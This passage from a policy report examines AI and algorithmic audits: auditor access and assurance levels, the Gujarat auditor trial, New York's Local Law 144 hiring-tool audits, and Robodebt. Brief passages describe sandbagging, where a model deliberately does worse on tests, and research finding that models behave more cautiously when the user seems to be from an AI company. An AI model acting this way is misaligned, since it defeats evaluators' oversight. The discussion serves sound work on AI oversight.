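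Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms on the company's premises, contracts that penalise leaks, and software that lets auditors analyse a model remotely without copying it. International nuclear inspectors already work on site under comparable constraints.

Documents are of limited use without someone to explain them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

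In September 2026, the heads of several frontier developers said they would let outside assessors work inside their companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that employee-like access to systems, staff and documents would let assessors examine risks that external tests cannot, such as how a developer controls the agents its own staff use. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

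On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised.

### How much confidence an audit can support

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much the auditor verified rather than took on trust.

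| Level | Time and estimated cost | Typical access | A conclusion it could support | What it could not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to elicit, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
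| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, test logs, decision records, interviews with staff | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training of models, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The company has not trained any undisclosed model above an agreed size | Collusion, or tampering with hardware or the monitoring equipment |
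| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including inspections of hardware at short notice | The company has kept to agreed restrictions even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography |

The cost estimates are very rough. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

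An audit at either of the lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness, but would probably not expose a company that set out to deceive, so a developer could have "passed an audit" at these levels while misleading its auditors. Several people who wrote the paper work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits, but the paper's scale helps readers see how little some audits can prove.

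### What the insurer's staff would not report

Suppose the insurer's auditor has several months, complete logs and permission to interview staff. The auditor compares the company's list of last year's claims with the payment records and finds that the list leaves out 12,000 claims decided by an older version of the software. The logs show that some reviewers approved claims in batches of forty within a few seconds. In an interview, an analyst says that the appeals measure has looked wrong for a year. Meeting minutes confirm that a manager kept it because staff bonuses depended on the reported error rate.

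These facts can stay hidden even if nobody at the company lies. To reveal them, the reviewers would have had to report their own shortcuts, and the analyst would have had to contradict a manager, who would then have had to cut colleagues' pay. An outside auditor has none of these ties and can compare what people say with the records.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence of how much damage this can do comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an Indian state where highly polluting plants had to hire and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial that the researchers ran there with the state's environmental regulator.

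Ordinary audits there were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but when independent engineers took readings, 59% did. Auditors reported readings just below the limit at 73% of plants, while the engineers found such readings at 19%. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the work would have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors had therefore probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

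The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

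Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water and at the dirtiest plants. A few plants under the old system had extreme readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect was about half as large. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

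The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit, so plants that slightly exceeded the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so their trial cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the incentive had an effect of its own, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. The researchers also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

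### What carries over to AI

Assessors of AI systems face the same conflict of interest. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually take part in outside assessments voluntarily and negotiate the terms in private. An assessor who embarrasses a developer may lose access to its next model, and this pressure remains even if a charity pays for the work.

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how assessors inside AI companies should work. It calls for assessors to keep editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings, and for AI companies not to own or govern them or have other significant business with them. These conditions are sensible but weaker than the ones in Gujarat, because a company can still choose its assessor and decide whether to invite it back. Brundage and colleagues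 suggest exploring payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy, but don't recommend any one of these options because there is little evidence about how well they work.

Repeat checks would suit an audit like the insurer's. Suppose a lenient auditor marks 30 of the 60 wrong decisions in the minority sample as correct. If a second team re-decides a random fifth of the audited claims, its sample should include about six of those 30. The chance that it includes none is about 0.1%.

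Other parts of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy for frontier AI. Auditors compared a measurable quantity with a fixed limit, and a second team of engineers could usually return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks. Frontier AI has few agreed limits, and a developer may have changed the model before a second team arrives. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Frequent rotation would also be wasteful because assessors may need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields for this reason.

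Assessors who work inside a company may also grow too close to it. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo warns that assessors will go to staff drinks and come to see the people they assess as friends.

Redaction is another point of dispute. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has said the company would not remove a finding for being unfavourable, but would keep the right to withhold legally privileged, proprietary or security-sensitive information. Readers of a redacted report cannot tell whether the redactions were justified. Brundage and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which METR read an unredacted safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

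### What audits miss

An audit finding can become outdated quickly. If the insurer's audit ends in June and its supplier updates the document reader in July, the error rate in the report may no longer be accurate. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when one of them changes. Automatic checks would track settings that change often, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a review. Once or twice a year, auditors would examine things that change more slowly, such as how the company makes decisions.

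Auditors may also overlook anything outside their criteria. An audit of the insurer's error rates might not reveal that customers wait three months for their money. Likewise, hiring software could pass one of New York's bias audits and still be bad at choosing employees.

Concealment is hardest to deal with when auditors do not know that something is missing. If a company openly refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. They suggest looking for undisclosed systems by accounting for how the company used its computing power, randomly sampling logs, and protecting or even rewarding whistleblowers. Auditors also have to allow for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

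An audit can also miss harms that nobody thought to test for. An outside auditor who used the same tests as OpenAI would also have missed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to spend some time trying to provoke failures without a fixed script. This makes unexpected harms less likely but cannot rule them out.

### Are the methods ready for frontier systems?

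Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that leading AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, which has made this question urgent.

Critics argue that auditors' methods lag behind the systems they audit. There is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. There may also be too few qualified auditors. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can properly examine that role's work.

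Testing is harder because models can respond differently depending on who seems to be using them. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, which gave frontier models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The differences were small on average, but they affect the people who do the testing. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones do not. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that samples of ordinary use do not help auditors anticipate new problems.

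Others reply that auditors can check many important facts without measuring a model's capabilities. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. If a developer claims that an automated monitor checks every action by its internal agents, an assessor can compare the monitor's records with the agents' logs. If the developer claims to have finished its safety tests before a release, the assessor can check the dates.

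Anthropic's search for security incidents shows why it would be useful for an auditor to check whether a company has searched all the relevant records. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, and staff came across those records only while preparing material for METR. An auditor could have compared the list of searched records with the records in the company's storage systems without knowing anything about the model's abilities.

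This approach depends on companies making claims specific enough to check. Brundage and colleagues find that developers often give vague accounts of how well their safeguards work and set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk. A company can also follow a bad procedure faithfully, as the insurer did when it counted appeals. Auditors with access to a developer's records and staff can already establish whether it kept its word on many points. They have much weaker grounds for concluding that a new model cannot do something dangerous.

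## What have audits required by law achieved?

In July 2023 New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, the first US law to require bias audits of automated hiring tools. Researchers and state auditors have since examined how employers, auditors and the city carried it out. Their findings, most of them discouraging, are the most detailed evidence available on what happens when a government requires AI audits.

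### Who has to do what

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines such a tool as software, based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods, whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law also covers agencies located in the city.

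The city's rules interpret "substantially assist" narrowly. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and experience 20%, the law does not apply because the score does not outweigh the interview, even if the score often determines who gets the job. The law also does not cover software that searches a database of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for anything.

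A covered employer has three duties. It must use a tool that has had an independent bias audit within the past year. It must post a summary of the results on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group is unknown. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

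Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500. Auditors must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

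### The impact ratio

The audit centres on one number, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 20% of the applicants in one group and 30% of those in the most successful group, the first group's impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. Auditors calculate the ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women. The law does not require them to look at age or disability.

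US federal agencies have long used a "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. It is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*, a study of the reports employers published under the law.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The city's guidance confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever an audit finds, though employers must still obey the laws against discrimination. In one of the city's examples of a proper audit, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Local Law 144 alone would not stop the employer from posting that figure and continuing to use the tool.

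The same example shows that a ratio can mean little when there are few applicants. It compares 3 of 12 Asian women with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, just below four-fifths. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

Partly for this reason, the rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, object that this excludes some of the people the law is meant to protect. Native Americans, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders each make up well below 2% of the city's population. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells auditing software, and they would abolish the exception. That change alone would produce many ratios that a single decision could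 move across the line. Combining several years of data for small groups seems better.

### What a good ratio can hide

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Employers rarely hire everyone in the top half, so this measure can miss a disparity among the applicants they choose. If 100 people apply from each of two groups and 50 from each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of those come from the first group, the ratio of interview rates is 2% / 18%, or 0.11.

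An auditor could report different results from the same ratings, depending on the cut-off for success. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas on a scale from 1 to 5. When they counted only a 5 as success, Black and Hispanic applicants succeeded more often than white ones, though the estimates were imprecise. When they counted a 4 or a 5, white applicants did better. When they counted 3 or above, the groups were nearly equal.

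Even a precise ratio doesn't show why a gap exists. One group of applicants may be better qualified, or the tool may be biased. To separate these possibilities, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, changing only the name, pronouns and other signs of race and sex. Eight language models, all now outdated, generally rated the women's versions moderately higher than the men's, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the white ones. Since the qualifications were identical, the models were responding to race and sex. But this test, like the insurer's paired claims, would miss a tool that penalised people for something linked to race, such as the languages they speak.

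The ratio also measures outcomes regardless of whether they were correct. Suppose 90% of claims are valid in both of the invented insurer's customer groups, and the system's only errors are refusals of valid claims. The system then approves 84% of the minority group's claims and 88.2% of everyone else's. The impact ratio is 0.95, well above four-fifths, even though the minority group's error rate is more than three times everyone else's.

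### How many employers published an audit?

Very few employers published anything at first. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found public results from five companies by mid-September 2023, ten weeks after enforcement began. Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of 19 audits in the first six months.

The best-known survey is *Null Compliance* (2024), in which Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) take the 5% publication rate they cite in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* from this survey.

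The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such tool, and others may use one in a way that falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider, such as a job applicant, who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, with six researchers spending hundreds of hours looking for all audit reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Not all such software scores people, and not every company hires in New York, but those exceptions alone do not easily explain the difference.

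The search took so long because the city has no central collection of audits. Employers put them in different parts of their websites, and some overwrote the previous year's audit with the new one. The researchers found 25 reports for 2023 but 2024 successors for only 13 of them. The remaining employers may have stopped using their tools or ignored the duty to repeat the audit annually.

### What the published audits contain

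In 53% of the 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a ratio this low, a group of non-white applicants had less than four-fifths of the success rate of a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern. One low ratio does not prove discrimination, because an audit reports many ratios, some for very small groups, but many of these tools had results that someone should have investigated.

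Basic errors were common. 54% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio higher than 1, which is impossible by definition because the ratio compares each group with the most successful one. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If professionals disagree about how to calculate a single ratio, they will probably disagree much more about the vaguer criteria in other audit laws. Cen and Alur also note that the city lets auditors decide how to get access to a tool and how to interpret the evidence.

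Missing data may matter more than arithmetic. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were far more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. If *s* is the number of people selected from a group, *n* the number who applied and *x* the number of applicants of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

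*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants from one group and 50% of those from the most successful group, which gives the first group a ratio of 0.90. Another 20 applicants did not state their race. If all 20 belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them, that group's ratio would be 0.75. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.08.

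In the worst case of this kind, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. That case is deliberately pessimistic, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still too high to treat the published ratios as settled.

Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The rules permit invented "test data" when there is not enough real data for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of reports used it. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could not test the tool at all.

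The rules also let employers pool their data, even for different kinds of job. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and the reports seemed to share some underlying results. Someone applying to one of these companies couldn't find out how the tool performed there.

Pooling results can hide discrimination. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study in which tools could pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role. The hypothetical figures below show one way this can happen.

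| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Warehouse worker | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.00 |

An audit that combines data across jobs can show perfect equality even when a hiring tool steers Black applicants towards the warehouse and white applicants towards management. In 62% of the published audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify which job the employer used the tool for.

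Companies still advertised their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone.

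### One violation or seventeen?

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective.

The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases. Their concerns included the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results.

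Nobody has confirmed these potential violations. But both teams had the same documents, so the difference in their findings must come largely from how they reviewed them. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook. It also had not asked the city's technology office for help, although it had an arrangement to do so and knew it lacked technical staff.

The sample probably made compliance look better than it was. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 names came from lists of companies that had published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply. Even a careful reading of their reports could not have revealed a company that used an unaudited tool and posted nothing.

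For those companies, the department relied on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

### Why the law has worked so poorly

Misrouted calls are fairly easy to fix. The reliance on complaints is a deeper problem, because the applicants who most need protection are the least likely to know they have grounds to complain. If an employer ignores the law, it sends no notice, and rejected applicants don't know that software was involved. That employer is much harder to catch than one that posts a slightly defective audit.

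Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decided. They have good reason to decide that it doesn't, because an audit costs money and publishing a low impact ratio might lead rejected applicants to sue. Fines could in theory reach half a million dollars in a year, but Gerchick and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action. A company that expected no inspection would therefore have a financial reason not to publish an audit.

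The third difficulty is that employers bear every duty under the law, though vendors usually control the software and often hold the data. Under the city's guidance, the vendor is not responsible for a bias audit. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that a vendor can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets, which leaves the employer responsible for a system it cannot inspect.

Hiring software also tends to consist of several parts. One company's program may read the CVs, another's may rank them, and the employer may set the score needed for an interview. If the first program garbles foreign job titles and the second gives unclear titles low marks, immigrants will be ranked lower, yet each vendor can truthfully say that its own product treats everyone alike. Sharma and Molamohammadi conclude that auditors should examine the whole system. That is sensible, but the employer would need contracts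 that require its vendors to cooperate, and a small employer has little power to demand them.

### What the city has changed

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because the department had hardly looked for such evidence. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training, regular use of the city's technical experts, and closer reviews that may include interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

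According to Timko and Schmidt, the agency declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found. These refusals are at least as important as what it agreed to, because the rejected measures were the most likely to reach employers that publish nothing. Timko and Schmidt have a stake in stricter enforcement, since they work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. However, their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

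DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* now lists the violations that people can report and lets them complain online without going through 311. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who had led the department for about ten months by November 2026. It names algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Law firms profit when clients worry about enforcement, but the extra staff and money are facts, and they weaken the department's old excuse.

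The New York City Council has been more cautious. Its *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and does not change the audit requirements for other employers.

### Would a better law have worked?

Supporters can fairly say that much of this criticism was possible only because of the law. Without it, nobody outside these companies would have seen 116 sets of results, however flawed. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino welcome the law as a step towards common standards for auditors, and they report that organisations that seek audits tend to take compliance seriously. Employers also had to ask their vendors for figures they might never have requested otherwise.

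Critics answer that a weak audit may be worse than none, because a company can use it to reassure applicants and regulators about a tool that nobody has properly examined, as with the vendor that advertised freedom from all bias. None of these evaluations measured whether hiring in New York became fairer, so neither side can show how the law affected applicants.

Much of the damage looks avoidable. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place in a machine-readable format. Each audit would state the tool's version and when the employer began using it, and old audits would stay available. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would require audits to use data from the past 12 months and from hiring in New York. They also propose that regulators randomly select a small share of audits and examine those systems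 thoroughly, running them with the developers and auditors to check the data. These checks resemble the repeat measurements in the Gujarat pollution trial, so this is one of the few proposals supported by some experimental evidence.

A collection of submitted audits would still miss employers that decide they are exempt. The law could require every large employer that uses hiring software to file a short statement with either an audit or its reasons for not needing one, because a false statement is easier to investigate than the absence of any filing.

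Other states have chosen different approaches. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that draws on New York's but replaces the compulsory audit with notices. From October 2027, employers must tell applicants the tool's name and purpose, the data it uses, and the sources of those data. If someone sues, courts may consider evidence of testing for bias. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, whether or not anyone has audited it. This gives employers a reason to act on a bad result, which Local Law 144 does not. But someone still has to discover the discrimination, and the Illinois agency has postponed its detailed rules on notices.

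### Large platforms in the European Union

The text of the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, addresses two of New York's problems. The European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that count as "very large", starting at 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a company cannot quietly decide that it is exempt. An audit also has consequences. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and recommends changes unless the opinion is fully positive. The company then has a month to set out what it will do and to justify any recommendation it rejects.

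These audits are annual and much broader than New York's. They cover the platform's duties under the Act, including its duties to assess and reduce risks to society, so auditors have to judge matters that no simple ratio can measure. The platform chooses and pays its auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat under the old system. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how long a firm can audit the same platform, but it does not assign auditors at random or pay them from a common fund.

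### Audits of frontier developers

The newest audit laws concern frontier developers, and they are untested. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California passed laws in September 2026 that create independent verification organisations and a register of auditors.

Some of New York's problems are unlikely to recur in audits of frontier AI developers. These developers are few and well known, so a missing audit would be easy to notice. They also build their own models, so they cannot blame a vendor for withholding the data. A register of auditors could exclude people with no relevant skill, which New York did not try to do, but it would not show that any particular audit was accurate.

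The lack of a pass mark is harder to overcome. New York had a simple formula and a threshold that US employers had known for decades, but still did not specify what should follow from a bad result. The risks of frontier AI often have no agreed measurement, let alone a threshold. Supporters of compulsory audits argue that waiting for a threshold would leave developers to invite assessors on their own terms. Critics fear that a law written too early will lock in poor methods. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino favour audits but share some of that fear. They warn that measuring the wrong things makes developers spend money on compliance without improving their systems.

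## Who must act on a warning, and who answers for harm?

An employer in New York can publish an audit showing that one group of applicants succeeds at a third of the rate of the leading group, and keep using the same hiring tool. Item-level review and monitoring can also produce warnings that no one acts on. Whether a warning leads to action depends on who has to respond and what happens to them if they don't.

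*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) proposes a narrow definition that suits this problem, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify their conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

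Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition of accountability, because without them the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences need not be punishments, and the forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot fine anyone, but they can often get redress for people, and a parliament may press a minister after reading their reports.

By this definition, nobody is accountable for the gap between the insurer's customer groups if a manager can ignore the analysts' report. The company becomes accountable if a regulator can demand an explanation and fine it.

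### What accountability adds to detection

Accountability can create a duty to act. The insurer could assign every alarm to someone, with a deadline and a default action if that person misses it. For example, if the responsible manager has not made a decision within 30 days, the system stops refusing claims from the affected group and passes them to claims handlers. Missing the deadline would then use up the company's time and money, which gives the manager a reason to decide.

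It can also provide redress. Repairing the software helps next year's customers, but not the 1,500 people in the minority group whose claims the system has already decided wrongly. If 3% of them appeal and win, appeals will correct 45 of those decisions. To find the rest, the insurer might have to reopen all 25,000 of the group's claims. At half an hour each, that would take 12,500 hours, nearly all of the 13,200 hours its ten reviewers work in a year. Few companies would volunteer to do this, so someone outside the company needs the power to order it.

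Finally, a forum can stop a system that works as intended but has a wrongful purpose. For example, the insurer's software might demand extra documents from customers over 80 because managers expect many of them to give up. The software makes no errors, so monitoring its accuracy would not reveal the problem. A court or regulator can ask whether the company is allowed to do this.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple automated rule and no machine learning. It is still one of the most useful cases for studying AI oversight, because several bodies examined it while it was running and a public inquiry later established what officials had known.

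The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, was looking for people it had overpaid. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with the earnings the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they could not, the department could treat the average as their real income and claim a debt.

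The arithmetic fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

The department piloted the scheme in 2015 and expanded it in 2016. The table shows how often somebody identified the problem before the government dealt with it.

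| Date | Who acted | What they did | What happened to the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services | Advised that averaging did not fit the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 omitted this |
| March 2017 | The Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Ruled that an average did not prove a debt | The department kept averaging |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman | Criticised confusing letters and poor help for the public | The department improved its communication and kept averaging |
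| August 2018 | An outside law firm | Wrote draft advice that averaging was unlawful | Officials left the advice as a draft |
| November 2019 | The Federal Court | Declared one woman's debt invalid, with the government's consent | The government stopped claiming debts on the basis of averages alone |
| May 2020 | The government | Promised refunds of A$721 million | The scheme closed the next month |

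The tribunal did its job in the cases it heard. Terry Carney, the member who made the March 2017 ruling, decided further cases the same way that year. But each ruling cancelled or sent back only one person's debt. Decisions at this level were not published and did not bind the department in other cases. The department could have appealed, but a loss might have produced a public ruling against the whole scheme. The department accepted the individual defeats and kept using the rule on everyone else.

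Something similar happened at first in the Federal Court, where Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in early 2019 and the department reduced it to zero before the court could rule on the method. Deanna Amato's case followed. The department had already taken her tax refund of about A$1,700, and this time the government conceded that the debt was invalid.

The Ombudsman looked at the whole scheme but concentrated on whether the department treated people fairly and explained itself clearly. The office did not settle whether the department had any right to the money, and the later inquiry found that officials had misled the office.

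In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement. He put the government's unlawful claims at A$1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, then traced who had known what. Its head, Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected this finding. Lawyers for the people who had received the demands used the inquiry's evidence to seek more money, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

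Robodebt had reviewers, appeals and an ombudsman, yet averaging continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling. It might have ended sooner if the agency had been required, once a tribunal rejected its method, to either appeal or stop using the method in similar cases. The Royal Commission recommended a more modest change, publishing first-level social security decisions that reach important legal conclusions. Publication would at least have let lawyers in later cases rely on those decisions.

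### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without referring her to the police.

The company and the people suing it agree on the outline of events. Automated software flagged the account, and people then reviewed it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account, but the company did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The attacker opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users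 who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public.

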